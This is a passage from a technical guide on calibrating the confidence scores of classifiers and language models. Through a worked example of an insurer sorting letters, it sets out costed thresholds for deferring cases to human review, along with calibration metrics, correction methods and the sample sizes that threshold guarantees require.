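Here n_m is the number of cases in bin m and n is the total. The insurer's three score bands can serve as bins.

| Raw score | Share of letters | Mean score | Accuracy | Gap | Share × gap |
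|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 or more | 60% | 0.995 | 0.980 | 0.015 | 0.0090 |
| 0.95 to 0.99 | 25% | 0.970 | 0.900 | 0.070 | 0.0175 |
| Below 0.95 | 15% | 0.900 | 0.713 | 0.187 | 0.0280 |
| ECE | | | | | 0.0545 |

The ECE is about 0.054. The mean score is above the accuracy in every band, so all of this error is overconfidence. Half of it comes from the lowest band, which holds only 15% of the letters. Guo and colleagues also describe the maximum calibration error, the largest gap in any band, for uses where one unreliable range of scores could do harm. The insurer's is 0.187.

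A bin can hide errors that cancel out. Suppose a bin from 0.80 to 0.90 holds 500 letters with a score of 0.81, of which 89% are right, and 500 with a score of 0.89, of which 81% are right. The mean score and the accuracy are both 0.85, so the bin adds nothing to the ECE. But every score in it is off by 0.08, and the letters with the lower score are right more often.

Narrower bins would reveal this, but they hold fewer cases, so chance alone produces gaps between the score and the share of correct answers. For a perfectly calibrated score of 0.9, the average gap is 0.07 in a bin of ten letters and below 0.01 in a bin of 1,000. *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (2020) describes how the binned figure can be systematically wrong and treats the E in ECE as standing for "estimated". *V-ECE* (2026) replaces the bins with a classifier trained on the scores, which avoids the choice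 of bins but adds the classifier's errors.

Published figures are also hard to compare because papers use different bins. Guo and colleagues use 15 bins of equal width, and *Know When You're Wrong* uses ten bins with equal numbers of cases.

### Why a proper scoring rule helps

Even without binning problems, a constant score of 0.92 would have an ECE of zero for the insurer. Researchers therefore often report a proper scoring rule as well. This is a penalty whose expected value is lowest when the score equals the true probability. The best-known one is the Brier score, the average of (s − y)², where s is the score and y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the true chance of a right answer is p, the expected penalty is

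p(1 − s)² + (1 − p)s² = (s − p)² + p(1 − p)

The last term does not depend on s, so the penalty is lowest at s = p. The Brier score needs no bins, and it improves when a score separates easy cases from hard ones. The table compares four scores for the insurer's letters, with every letter in a band given the band's mean score. AUROC measures how well a score ranks cases, and random guessing gives 0.5.

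| Score | ECE | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.92 for every letter | 0 | 0.50 | 0.074 |
| 0.6 if right, 0.4 if wrong | 0.40 | 1.00 | 0.160 |
| Raw score | 0.054 | 0.79 | 0.072 |
| Raw score replaced by the band's accuracy | 0 | 0.79 | 0.065 |

The raw score has an only slightly lower (better) Brier score than the constant. Separating the letters into bands lowers the Brier score by 0.009, but overconfidence raises it by 0.007.

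The Brier score can also mislead when read alone. The confidence score that gives every right answer 0.6 and every wrong answer 0.4 comes last on the Brier score, although changing 0.6 to 1 and 0.4 to 0 would make it perfect. An operator should therefore also look at a ranking measure.

### Three ways to correct a score

The insurer corrects the model's score by fitting a calibration map to a calibration set, preferably of letters that the model did not see in training. Three kinds of map are common.

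Temperature scaling fits only one number, T, and divides the log-odds of the score by it. At T = 2, the log-odds of a raw score of 0.99 fall from 4.60 to 2.30, which gives the corrected score of about 0.91 mentioned earlier.

Software chooses the T with the lowest average of −ln p on the calibration set, where p is the probability the corrected score gave to the actual outcome. Lek and colleagues used the same penalty to compare guard models, and it is also a proper scoring rule.

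Platt scaling fits two numbers, a and b, in the same way. With z as the log-odds of the raw score,

corrected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−(a·z + b)))

Temperature scaling is the special case with b = 0, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) points out.

Isotonic regression assumes no formula. It fits a function that never falls as the raw score rises, choosing the one with the lowest squared error. Software sorts the cases by score and merges neighbouring groups wherever the lower-scoring group has the higher accuracy. Suppose five letters score 0.70, 0.80, 0.85, 0.90 and 0.95, and the outcomes are wrong, right, wrong, right and right. The second letter has a lower score than the third but a higher accuracy, so the software merges them into a group with an accuracy of 0.5. The corrected scores are 0, 0.5, 0.5, 1 and 1.

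If the insurer fits all three methods to its bands, again using the mean scores, it gets the following.

| Mean raw score | Temperature (T = 1.54) | Platt (a = 0.97, b = −1.19) | Isotonic | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.995 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| 0.97 | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| ECE | 0.022 | 0.002 | 0 | |

Platt scaling fits well here because the true odds of a right answer are roughly a quarter of the stated odds in every band, and b can correct for that. Temperature scaling has no equivalent of b, so it leaves the lowest band overconfident by 9 percentage points and makes the top band slightly underconfident. If the insurer put all letters in one bin, these errors would partly cancel and the ECE would appear to be only 0.009. The isotonic column is perfect only because the insurer tests it on the letters used to fit it, and a fair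 test would use different letters.

#### How each method can fail

Mattei and Loureiro (2026), in *The Well-Tempered Classifier*, prove that there is a single best temperature T if the calibration set contains at least one error. If it contains none, the best temperature is zero, which pushes every score to 1. This is a danger for accurate models. One that is right 99% of the time has a 67% chance of making no errors on 40 calibration cases. Mattei and Loureiro suggest either smoothing the fit slightly or keeping T at 1 or above, so that the correction can never raise confidence.

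Platt scaling can fail when the relationship between raw and true log-odds is not a straight line. It can also fit chance patterns in a small calibration set more easily than temperature scaling can. If the slope a is negative, low raw scores become high ones. This reversal may be correct for the model whose higher log-probabilities predicted wrong answers when its reasoning was on, but in a small sample it may be due to chance.

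Isotonic regression is the most flexible of the three methods and the most affected by chance. In the five-letter example, it gave two letters a score of 1 because the model happened to get both right. A new letter in that range would also get a score of 1, and if the model got it wrong, the −ln p penalty would be infinite.

All three methods also assume that future letters resemble the calibration set.

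#### The ranking stays the same

Temperature scaling of a single score and Platt scaling with a positive a are both strictly increasing functions. If g is strictly increasing, then g(s₁) > g(s₂) exactly when s₁ > s₂, so every pair of letters keeps its order. AUROC depends only on the order within pairs, so neither method can change it.

For the same reason, a threshold of t on the raw score selects exactly the same letters for delivery as a threshold of g(t) on the corrected score. An insurer that chooses its threshold by counting errors among labelled letters gains nothing by calibrating first. Calibration is useful when someone relies on the value of the score, for example to forecast how many of tomorrow's delivered letters will be wrong or to compare the scores of two models.

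Isotonic regression can lose some of the ranking because it often makes different scores equal, though it never reverses their order. In the five-letter example, the letters that scored 0.80 and 0.85 now have the same score, so no threshold can separate them.

Temperature scaling has a similar complication when there are more than two categories. The standard version rescales all the category probabilities together:

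new p_k = p_k^(1/T) / Σ_j p_j^(1/T)

Mattei and Loureiro show that this gives the same result as dividing the logits by T, so an operator who has only the probabilities can use it. It never changes a letter's top category, but it can change which of two letters has the higher top score. Suppose letter A has a top probability of 0.99 with the rest spread evenly over nine other categories, and letter B has 0.98 with the rest on a single one. At T = 2, A falls to 0.77 and B only to 0.875. An operator who wants to keep the letters in their original order can apply T to the log-odds of the top score alone.

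### Overconfident image classifiers

Guo and colleagues made temperature scaling popular by showing how poorly calibrated newer neural networks were. They compared LeNet, a small network design from 1998, with a 110-layer network on photographs of 100 kinds of object. The newer network was more accurate, but its ECE was 16.5%, compared with 4.9% for LeNet. Fitting a single temperature reduced the newer network's ECE to 1.3%.

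Guo and colleagues start their explanation with the training penalty, which is the same −ln p. Once a large network classifies nearly all its training examples correctly, it can still reduce the penalty by becoming more confident. In one training run, the test error fell from 29% to 27% while the probabilities got worse. They did not claim to have proved the cause.

Temperature scaling had the lowest ECE in 10 of the 19 tests, and more flexible methods often did worse. Matrix scaling, an extension of Platt scaling to many categories, has 10,100 adjustable numbers when there are 100 categories. It raised the large network's ECE from 16.5% to 25.5% because it fitted chance patterns in the calibration set. On a collection of news articles where the ECE was already below 1%, temperature scaling raised it slightly.

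### Language models before and after post-training

A language model starts as a base model, trained only to predict text. Developers then post-train it to follow instructions and give answers that people or automatic graders prefer. Nearly every model an organisation can rent has been post-trained, which tends to worsen calibration.

*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) found that base models were well calibrated on the meaning of their answers, even at a billion parameters or fewer. Post-training could break this calibration, and so could reasoning. On mathematics problems, base models were calibrated when they had to answer at once but not when they could reason first. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) partly blames benchmarks. Most score "I don't know" as zero, the same as a wrong answer, so a model loses nothing by guessing.

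*BaseCal* (Tan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used the base model to correct its post-trained version. The paper first measured how much post-training worsened calibration in Olmo2, an open model family whose developers published a copy after each stage of post-training. On general-knowledge questions, the ECE rose from 0.163 after the first stage to 0.196 after the second and 0.212 after the third.

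They then tested two corrections, neither of which needs labelled answers:

- ReEval passes the question and the post-trained model's answer through the base model. The score is the average probability that the base model gives to the tokens of that answer.
- Proj avoids running the base model on every request. It fits a linear map from the post-trained model's last-layer activations to the base model's, then passes the result through the base model's output layer to get the token probabilities.

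Across three models of 7 or 8 billion parameters and five sets of questions, the average ECE was 0.370 for the raw token probabilities, 0.164 for ReEval and 0.186 for Proj. Temperature scaling with labelled answers averaged 0.087 and beat ReEval in 12 of the 15 combinations of model and question set, so it is the better first choice for an operator who has labels. BaseCal is more attractive when labels are missing or the questions vary a lot, since a temperature fitted on one set of questions often did poorly on another.

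Tan and colleagues also report that Proj gave higher accuracy than the raw score at every threshold from 0.5 to 0.95. This doesn't show that Proj ranks answers better, because a less confident score lets fewer answers past the same threshold, which can raise accuracy without improving the ranking. Comparing the two scores at thresholds that accept the same share of answers would show whether Proj ranks them better.

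Both methods require at least the output-layer weights of the post-trained model's base version, and Proj also requires activations. An insurer that rents a commercial model can use neither. The tests mainly covered short factual questions, so the benefit for sorting letters is uncertain.

### When a corrected score is still of little use

An operator with text-only access can still correct the confidence a model states in words. Wu, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026), in *BAS*, asked twelve models for an answer and a confidence score. The models were reasonably well calibrated on multiple-choice medical questions, with an ECE between 2.6% and 14.2%. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions that the models mostly got wrong, the ECE was between 49% and 84%.

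Their Behavioral Alignment Score (BAS) measures how useful a confidence score is for deciding whether to deliver an answer. For a threshold t, a delivered right answer earns 1, a delivered wrong answer costs t/(1 − t), and a withheld answer earns 0. Averaging over all thresholds from 0 to 1 gives

right answer: s

wrong answer: s + ln(1 − s)

Under BAS, a right answer given with a confidence of 0.99 scores 0.99, and a wrong one scores about −3.6. A system that never answers scores 0. BAS is a proper scoring rule, and it penalises confident errors much more than right answers given with low confidence.

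BAS can reveal differences that ECE misses. On SimpleQA, Llama 3.3 and Mistral Medium had almost the same ECE, at 68.1% and 68.8%, and ranked answers about equally well. But Llama 3.3 had a BAS of −2.97, compared with −1.26 for Mistral Medium, because it gave more of its wrong answers a confidence close to 1.

Wu and colleagues then fitted isotonic regression to 1,000 labelled questions and tested it on 1,000 others. The last column of the table gives the BAS each model would get if every answer had the same confidence score, equal to the model's overall accuracy a. This BAS is a + (1 − a)·ln(1 − a).

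| Model | Accuracy | ECE before | ECE after | BAS before | BAS after | BAS with one score for all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 8.9% | 88.6% | 3.6% | −3.86 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| GPT-oss-120B | 12.0% | 64.2% | 6.0% | −0.66 | 0.000 | 0.008 |
| Grok-3-Mini | 19.6% | 60.7% | 1.7% | −0.88 | 0.026 | 0.021 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 19.4% | 68.1% | 1.5% | −2.97 | 0.024 | 0.020 |
| Phi-4 | 8.5% | 84.1% | 1.8% | −3.63 | 0.004 | 0.004 |

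The correction cut the ECE, which had ranged from 61% to 89%, to 6% or less. BAS rose from well below zero to about zero, so the scores no longer misled the operator into delivering wrong answers. But they were still only about as useful as giving every answer the same score. Llama 3.3's BAS was 0.024, and it could have reached 0.194 if the model's score had separated right from wrong answers perfectly.

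The ranking results are consistent with this. Wu and colleagues averaged the selective risk over all levels of coverage. For Llama 3.3 on SimpleQA, random ranking would give about 0.81 and perfect ranking about 0.49. The raw confidence gave 0.75, and isotonic regression cannot improve the order of the answers. An operator who required 90% confidence after the correction would probably deliver very few answers. That is the correct result, because the model is right only one time in five and its confidence does little to show which answers are right.

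The correction can work with far fewer than 1,000 labelled questions. With GPT-oss-120B, using 50 brought the ECE down to 6.3%. Another run with 100 left it at 9.3%, so small calibration sets give somewhat erratic results. With ten questions, the ECE was 23.9%.

Changing the prompt also helped. When Wu and colleagues asked for three candidate answers with probabilities adding up to 1, Llama 3.3's BAS rose from −2.97 to −0.25, with no labels and still only one call to the model. This too mainly reduced overconfidence and hardly changed the ranking.

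Newer models and easier tasks can give better rankings. In *Calibrated Trust, Not Sharper Prediction* (2026), GPT-5.5's own score had an AUROC of 0.851 on 200 cases. A pipeline meant to handle uncertainty better gave 0.783 with the same model, though the margins of error overlapped.

*Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) reports that most published AUROCs for factual questions fall between 0.70 and 0.85. In its simulation, an operator with an AUROC of 0.71 must withhold 52% of the right answers to reduce the error rate from 25% to 5%. The share of right answers withheld falls below 5% only when the AUROC reaches about 0.95.

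## Which threshold costs least?

With a well-calibrated score, the insurer knows how likely the model is to be wrong about a letter. To choose a threshold, it also needs the cost of an error and of a review. Suppose a misdirected letter costs 60 euros on average, in delay, rework and lost customers, and a clerk's review costs 4 euros.

### The cost rule

If the model has a probability p of being wrong about a letter, the two possible actions have these expected costs:

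deliver: p × cost of an error

defer: cost of a review

The daily total is a sum over letters, so the insurer minimises it by choosing the cheaper action for each one. It should defer when

p > cost of a review / cost of an error

The break-even is 4/60, an error probability of 6.7%, so the insurer should deliver letters with a calibrated confidence of at least 93.3%.

This rule is usually credited to C. K. Chow, whose *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970) described when a pattern-recognition system should reject a case instead of classifying it. Elkan's *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (2001) set out the general principle for errors with different costs, which is to choose the action with the lowest expected cost. A bank may therefore be right to refuse a large card payment even when it is probably legitimate.

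Suppose the model labels two letters "change of address", each with 95% confidence. For the first letter, the remaining 5% is on "complaint". If a misfiled complaint costs 200 euros, delivering the letter has an expected cost of 10 euros, and the insurer should defer. For the second letter, the remaining 5% is on a category where a mistake costs 20 euros, so the expected cost is 1 euro and the insurer should deliver. A single confidence threshold treats both letters the same. *Optimal Model Activation Policies for Inference Networks of Large Language Models* (2026) shows that, under a mild assumption, the best policy for passing cases from a small model to a larger one has a separate threshold for each predicted category.

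The rule assumes that the probabilities are right, that the insurer knows both costs, and that clerks always have time for another letter and always correct the error. In practice, clerks miss some errors.

### The insurer's thresholds in euros

| Threshold | Errors delivered | Letters reviewed | Cost of errors | Cost of reviews | Total per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 800 | 0 | €48,000 | €0 | €48,000 |
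| 0.95 | 370 | 1,500 | €22,200 | €6,000 | €28,200 |
| 0.99 | 120 | 4,000 | €7,200 | €16,000 | €23,200 |
| Review everything | 0 | 10,000 | €0 | €40,000 | €40,000 |

The 0.99 threshold costs least. The model misclassifies about 10% of letters with confidence scores between 0.95 and 0.99, which is above the break-even error rate, and about 2% of those with scores above 0.99.

An insurer that trusted the raw scores would set the threshold at 0.95 and deliver the letters in the middle band, because their mean score of 0.97 suggests an error rate of 3%. It would expect to pay 12,300 euros a day but would pay 28,200, which is 5,000 more than at a threshold of 0.99.

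With the same model and letters, raising the review cost from 4 to 8 euros doubles the break-even to 13.3%. A threshold of 0.95 then costs less than 0.99, at 34,200 euros against 39,200. Among the options in the table, 0.99 is cheapest for any review cost between 1.20 and 6 euros, so the insurer doesn't need to know that cost exactly.

Gupta (2026) did the same calculation in *Cost-Aware Abstention for LLM-Based IT Ticket Classification* for 9,567 help-desk tickets in eight categories. A review cost 1 unit and a misrouted ticket cost 5. The classifier was a logistic regression on word frequencies.

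| Threshold | Coverage | Accuracy of routed tickets | Cost per ticket |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 84.7% | 0.763 |
| 0.50 | 81.0% | 92.1% | 0.510 |
| 0.60 | 70.5% | 95.0% | 0.472 |
| 0.70 | 60.1% | 96.8% | 0.494 |
| 0.80 | 48.7% | 98.2% | 0.556 |
| 0.90 | 33.7% | 99.4% | 0.673 |

At these costs, the break-even error probability is 20%, so the threshold should be 0.80 if the scores are calibrated. But 0.60 was the cheapest threshold on both a separate calibration set and the test tickets. The classifier was underconfident, since the table implies that it was right about 85% of the time on tickets scoring between 0.60 and 0.70. Using 0.80 instead would have cost 18% more. An operator with labelled cases can avoid this mistake, and the insurer's opposite one, by adding up the costs at each threshold instead of treating the score as a probability.

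Sometimes the cheapest policy is to automate nothing. Gupta also tried four language models, including GPT-4o-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, giving them the category names and at most 24 examples. The best was right on 47.7% of tickets. After isotonic correction, seven of the eight setups deferred all 1,000 test tickets at the break-even threshold, and the other delivered only 19. In one setup, GPT-4o-mini gave every ticket a confidence of 1.000 but was right on 45.9%. Delivering all its answers would have cost about 2.7 units per ticket, compared with 1 unit for reviewing every ticket.

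### Putting a price on errors

The cost of a review is fairly easy to estimate. For a content-moderation system, *LLM Performance Predictors* (2026) multiplies the reviewers' time by their hourly pay. It bases the cost of an error on the income a business would lose when customers leave, which is much more of a guess.

Operators can also make accounting mistakes. Elkan's example is the cost table that came with a well-known dataset of German loan applicants. It listed a cost of 5 for lending to a customer who defaults, 1 for refusing a good customer and 0 for refusing a bad one. But refusing either customer has the same effect on the bank's money, so both refusals should have the same cost. Whoever wrote the table had counted a missed profit as a cost without measuring the other entries from the same baseline.

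The insurer would make a similar mistake if it counted a 60-euro loss for every delivered error and also a 60-euro gain for every error a clerk caught. This counts each error twice and halves the break-even point. With reviews at 8 euros, the insurer would choose a threshold of 0.99 instead of 0.95 and waste 5,000 euros a day.

### Error budgets and limited review time

A risk-coverage curve plots selective risk against coverage, with one point for each threshold. The insurer's curve passes through 2.0% risk at 60% coverage, 4.4% at 85% and 8.0% at 100%. The curve doesn't include costs, so it doesn't show which threshold is cheapest, but it is useful for comparing confidence scores.

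*What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) compares a score's curve with the best one possible for a model of the same accuracy. The insurer's model is right 92% of the time, so a perfect ranking would let it automate 92% of letters without error. Clerks would read only the 800 letters the model sorts wrongly each day, which would cost 3,200 euros. A better score could therefore save the insurer at most 20,000 euros a day.

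Many organisations choose a point on the curve without putting a price on errors. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021), in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, note that prices are hard to state when errors and reviews are measured in different units, such as injuries and working hours. They compared three goals: the lowest total cost, the highest coverage within an error budget, and the lowest selective risk at a required coverage. All three lead to a rule that accepts cases below some error probability and rejects those above it, and only the cut-off differs between them. If necessary, the rule chooses at random which cases exactly at the cut-off to accept.

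Suppose the insurer's management allows a selective risk of up to 5%. The 0.95 threshold gives the highest coverage within this limit, but it costs 5,000 euros a day more than 0.99. This is possible because the limit applies to the average error rate, while the cost rule applies to each additional letter. At 0.95 the average is 4.4%, but only because the 6,000 safest letters offset the middle band, where one letter in ten is wrong. Franc and colleagues' formula can also accept individual cases whose risk is above the limit, since its cut-off for a single case is the limit plus an amount that is never negative. A limit can also be too strict. At 1%, none of the insurer's three thresholds would qualify.

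If the clerks can read only 1,500 letters a day, the insurer has to use a threshold of 0.95, whatever an error costs. *Binary Classification with Bounded Abstention Rate* (2019) studies this situation, where the limit is how fast people can process deferred cases. The insurer can still use the cost rule to decide whether to hire. Reviewing one more letter from the middle band costs 4 euros and prevents an expected loss of 6 euros, so hiring more clerks would save money.

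When review time is short, a letter with a small chance of a large error can be more worth reviewing than a more doubtful one. A 5% chance of a 200-euro error is worth 10 euros to prevent, while a 30% chance of a 10-euro error is worth 3. Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift*, prove that the operator should send reviewers the cases with the largest expected saving, and that each further review is then expected to save no more than the one before. *Risk Is Not Review Value* (2026) adds that priority should also depend on whether a reviewer can act on the error. In its test, ranking by review value nearly tied with ranking by risk alone on one measure when reviewers could see 20% of cases. Ranking by value did better on another measure, but this result depends on the benchmark's assumptions about which kinds of error reviewers can act on.

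### Rare harms and false alarms

The insurer's model makes errors on 8% of letters. Harmful requests to a chatbot may be far rarer, and then most alarms are false even if the detector is good. Bayes' rule gives the share of flagged requests that are really harmful:

P(harmful | flagged) = b × r / (b × r + (1 − b) × f)

Here b is the base rate, r is the share of harmful requests that the detector catches, and f is the share of harmless ones that it wrongly flags. In the earlier example of the insurer's check for hidden instructions (10 bad cases in 10,000, r of 90% and f of 1%), the detector raises about 109 alarms, of which 9 are real. With a higher base rate, a larger share of the same detector's alarms would be real.

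| Harmful requests in 10,000 | Real alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 100 | 8% |
| 100 | 90 | 99 | 48% |
| 1,000 | 900 | 90 | 91% |

Whether 8% is acceptable depends on what happens to flagged requests. If a person reviews all 109 at 4 euros each, finding a harmful one costs about 48 euros, which may be cheap. If the system blocks them instead, it turns away about 100 harmless requests to stop nine harmful ones.

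A score also changes its meaning with the base rate. Elkan shows how to correct a probability for a new base rate, provided that harmful and harmless cases each look the same as before. In terms of odds,

new odds = old odds × (new base-rate odds / old base-rate odds)

If an operator calibrates a guard model on a test set in which half the requests are harmful, a risk score of 0.90 means odds of 9 to 1 that a request is harmful. If only 1 request in 1,000 is harmful in deployment, the odds for the same score fall to 9 to 999, a probability of about 0.9%.

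#### Accuracy and F1

The detector in the example is right on 99.0% of the 10,000 requests. A detector that never flagged anything would be useless, yet it would be right on 99.9%, so accuracy is a poor way to compare them.

The F1 score, used earlier to compare judges and guards, can be written as

F1 = 2 × real alarms / (2 × real alarms + false alarms + misses)

F1 ignores the harmless requests that pass, so a detector that never flags anything scores 0. But it gives a miss and a false alarm equal weight. The detector that catches nine harmful requests with about 100 false alarms has an F1 of 0.15. At a stricter threshold, it might catch five with five false alarms, for an F1 of 0.50. If each flag costs 4 euros to review, the first threshold is still cheaper whenever a missed harmful request costs more than about 99 euros. F1 also depends on the base rate. On a test set where half the requests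 are harmful, the detector would score 0.94 at the first threshold.

An operator should instead report r and f separately so that anyone can recompute the results for another base rate. The operator should also report the number of real alarms, false alarms and misses expected on a normal day, and the total cost at the assumed prices. If the system defers doubtful answers, the report should include coverage and selective risk.

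### Two thresholds with review in between

A guard that can deliver, block or send a case to a person needs two thresholds. If p is the probability that a case is bad, the expected costs are

deliver: p × cost of a miss

block: (1 − p) × cost of a false alarm

review: cost of a review

The operator should deliver when p is below (cost of a review / cost of a miss), block when p is above 1 − (cost of a review / cost of a false alarm), and review everything in between.

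Yu and colleagues give an example of a frozen classifier that predicts whether the Columbia River will be warmer than 18°C, which can harm salmon. They set the cost of missing a warm day at 100, a false alarm at 3 and an expert's review at 1. A day counts as safe only if the probability of warm water is below 1%, and as warm if it is above about 67%. An expert reviews the days in between. This review range extends further below 50% than above it because a miss costs much more than a false alarm.

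A more expensive review narrows the band. Above a cost of about 2.9, the band disappears and a single threshold remains:

cost of a false alarm / (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss) = 3/103, or 2.9%

*Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention for Imbalanced High-Stakes Decision Support* (2026) uses the same single threshold for its baseline. It also derives a similar upper limit on the cost of review, but for another way of picking ambiguous cases.

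The lower threshold of 1% proved hard to use. Yu and colleagues trained a small model to predict the classifier's errors from six groups of signals. The model ranked errors slightly better than the classifier's own confidence did (AUROC of 0.889 versus 0.869), but it cost more (0.567 per day versus 0.416). It had to tell risks just below 1% from those just above, after training on 1,195 days, about 98 of which were errors. It sent 44% of test days to the expert, compared with 31% for confidence alone.

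### When an error is catastrophic or its cost is disputed

As errors become more harmful, the break-even probability falls towards zero. In Wu and colleagues' scoring system, a threshold of 0.9 implies that a wrong answer does 9 times as much harm as a right one does good. At 0.99 the ratio is 99, and at 0.999 it is 999.

Suppose one kind of mistake, such as sending out the whole customer database, would cost the insurer 10 million euros. At 4 euros per review, the break-even is one error in 2.5 million cases. The insurer handles 10,000 letters a day, so it would have to check every letter for 250 days to expect even one error at that rate. No score can be verified to this level, and a stricter threshold will not stop a mistake that gets the top confidence score. The insurer should prevent the mistake another way, for instance by giving the model no access to the database.

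An operator can set a separate limit for errors that are serious but not ruinous. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (Lonkar, 2026) proposes this for software that reads invoices and bank statements, where turning 1,250.00 into 12,500.00 matters more than misreading a letter in a paragraph. Each critical field has its own maximum error rate, and good results elsewhere cannot make up for exceeding it. The test compares this maximum with an upper bound on the error rate instead of the observed rate. The proposal is theoretical and comes with no experiments.

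Managers often don't need to agree on the exact cost of an error to choose a threshold. At 4 euros per review, a threshold of 0.99 is cheapest for the insurer at any error cost between 40 and 200 euros, so managers don't need to settle whether an error costs 60 or 150 euros. If some of them think it costs 300, they do need to settle it, because at that cost the insurer should review every letter. Gupta tested 16 combinations of review and error costs. With the cost of a review set at 1, raising the cost of a wrong route from 2 to 20 moved the chosen threshold from 0.39 to 0.79. In 14 of the 16 combinations, the chosen policy cost less than both routing everything and deferring everything.

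Some operators add a safety margin by making a threshold stricter than the estimated costs require, as Anthropic has done with its guards. In Gupta's figures, overestimating the cost of an error is less expensive than underestimating it. If a wrong route really costs 5, an operator that uses a threshold of 0.80 instead of 0.60 pays 18% too much. If a wrong route really costs 20, an operator that uses 0.60 instead of 0.80 pays about 45% too much. A margin also allows for harm left out of the estimates, such as the effect of a lost claim on a customer who badly needs the money.

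But a margin also costs money. If the insurer reviewed every letter instead of using a threshold of 0.99, it would pay 24,000 euros a day for 6,000 more reviews and prevent 120 errors, at 200 euros per error. Uncertainty about the cost of an error doesn't by itself justify a margin, because expected cost rises in proportion to that cost, so the insurer can use the average. If an error is equally likely to cost 60 or 400 euros, the insurer should use 230. That is above 200 euros, so it already justifies full review, and a further margin would count the possibility of a 400-euro error twice.

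Safety margins can also accumulate without anyone noticing. If a manager doubles the 60 euros to be safe and an engineer doubles the result, the rule uses 240 euros and the insurer reviews everything, although neither chose that policy. Adding any margin to the cost figure only once, with a written reason, is better. Lonkar recommends fixing weights and limits before anyone examines the test results, which also prevents people from adjusting the costs to justify a threshold they already prefer.

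## How many labelled cases does a threshold need, and does it carry over?

The insurer compared its thresholds on 10,000 letters that clerks had checked. Many operators have only a few hundred labelled cases, and in a sample that small a poor threshold can look good by luck. Suppose that 3% of accepted cases (those that score above the threshold, so the system would deliver the answer) are wrong, and the operator will tolerate 2%. If it checks 100 accepted cases, it has a 42% chance of finding two errors or fewer and approving the threshold. With 1,000 accepted cases, the chance of finding 20 or fewer is about 3%.

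### What a small sample can show

The true error rate can be above zero even when a sample contains no errors. If the true rate is r, the chance of seeing no errors in n accepted cases is (1 − r)ⁿ. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below r, the operator needs enough error-free cases to make this chance at most 5%.

| Error rate to rule out | Accepted cases needed, all correct |
|---|---|
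| 5% | 59 |
| 2% | 149 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

The number of accepted cases needed is roughly 3 divided by the rate. At a threshold of 0.99, the insurer delivers 60% of its letters, so clerks must label about 500 letters to get 299 accepted ones.

Most samples contain some errors. For k errors in n accepted cases, the operator can compute an exact upper bound b, often called the Clopper–Pearson bound, by solving

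Σ_{j=0}^{k} C(n, j) · bʲ · (1 − b)ⁿ⁻ʲ = 0.05

The left side is the chance of seeing k errors or fewer if the true rate is b. With 6 errors in 300 cases, the observed rate is 2% but the bound is 3.9%. The insurer's full day of letters had 120 errors among the 6,000 that scored at least 0.99. That is also 2%, but the bound is only 2.3%.

### Trying many thresholds on the same cases

The bound holds for one threshold that the operator fixed before looking at the labels. An operator that tries 20 thresholds and keeps the best-looking one may pick one that did well by luck. If all 20 have a true error rate of 5% and the operator tests each on a separate set of 100 accepted cases, any one threshold has a 3.7% chance of showing at most one error, but the chance that at least one of the 20 does so is 53%. Thresholds tested on the same letters share most of their accepted cases, so the real chance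 is lower, but the chosen threshold still tends to look better than it is.

The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the allowed 5% chance of being wrong by the number of thresholds. With 20 thresholds, each gets 0.25%. The operator then needs 597 correct cases instead of 299 to rule out a 1% error rate, and the bound for 6 errors in 300 rises from 3.9% to about 5.5%. The operator can instead choose a threshold on half of the labelled cases and test only that threshold on the other half. This needs no correction but leaves half as many cases for the test.

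### Three methods with guarantees

Selection with guaranteed risk, a method from *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017), reduces the number of thresholds to try. It has four steps.

1. Sort the m labelled cases by confidence.
2. Start with the threshold in the middle and compute the exact upper bound on the error rate of the accepted cases.
3. If the bound is below the target, try a looser threshold, and otherwise a stricter one, halving the remaining range each time.
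4. After about log₂ m steps, report the last threshold and its bound.

With 5,000 cases, the method takes only 13 steps, so it divides the allowed chance of failure, δ, by 13 rather than by thousands. If the labelled and new cases are independent draws from the same distribution, the selective risk on new cases exceeds the reported bound with a probability below δ. This holds for a score of any quality, but a poor score may produce a bound far above the target, so the operator has to check the bound as well as the threshold.

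Geifman and El-Yaniv tested the method on small photographs of ten kinds of object, using about 5,000 labelled images and a δ of 0.1%. With a target error rate of 1%, the system accepted 78.6% of fresh images and misclassified 0.92% of those. With a target of 5%, it accepted 96.0% and misclassified 4.9%. The error rate on fresh images stayed below the bound for all six targets.

Conformal risk control gives a guarantee on average. The operator counts a loss of 1 for each labelled case that the system would deliver with a wrong answer, and 0 for every other case, including the deferred ones. It then picks the loosest threshold for which

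(delivered errors + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ limit

Here n counts all labelled cases, and the 1 added to the numerator allows for the next case being an error. The chance that the next case is delivered with a wrong answer is then at most the limit, averaged over all the calibration sets the operator might have drawn. This assumes exchangeability, meaning that the labelled cases and the new one were equally likely to arrive in any order.

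If half of all possible calibration sets led to an error rate of 3% and the other half to 5%, the method would meet a limit of 4% on average, but an insurer that sets its threshold once would have an even chance of a 5% error rate. For this reason, Uddin, Khider and Bauer (2026) prefer a high-probability guarantee in *Proactive Routing to Interpretable Surrogates with Distribution-Free Safety Guarantees*. The method's limit applies to wrong deliveries as a share of all cases, which is lower than the selective risk whenever the system defers anything.

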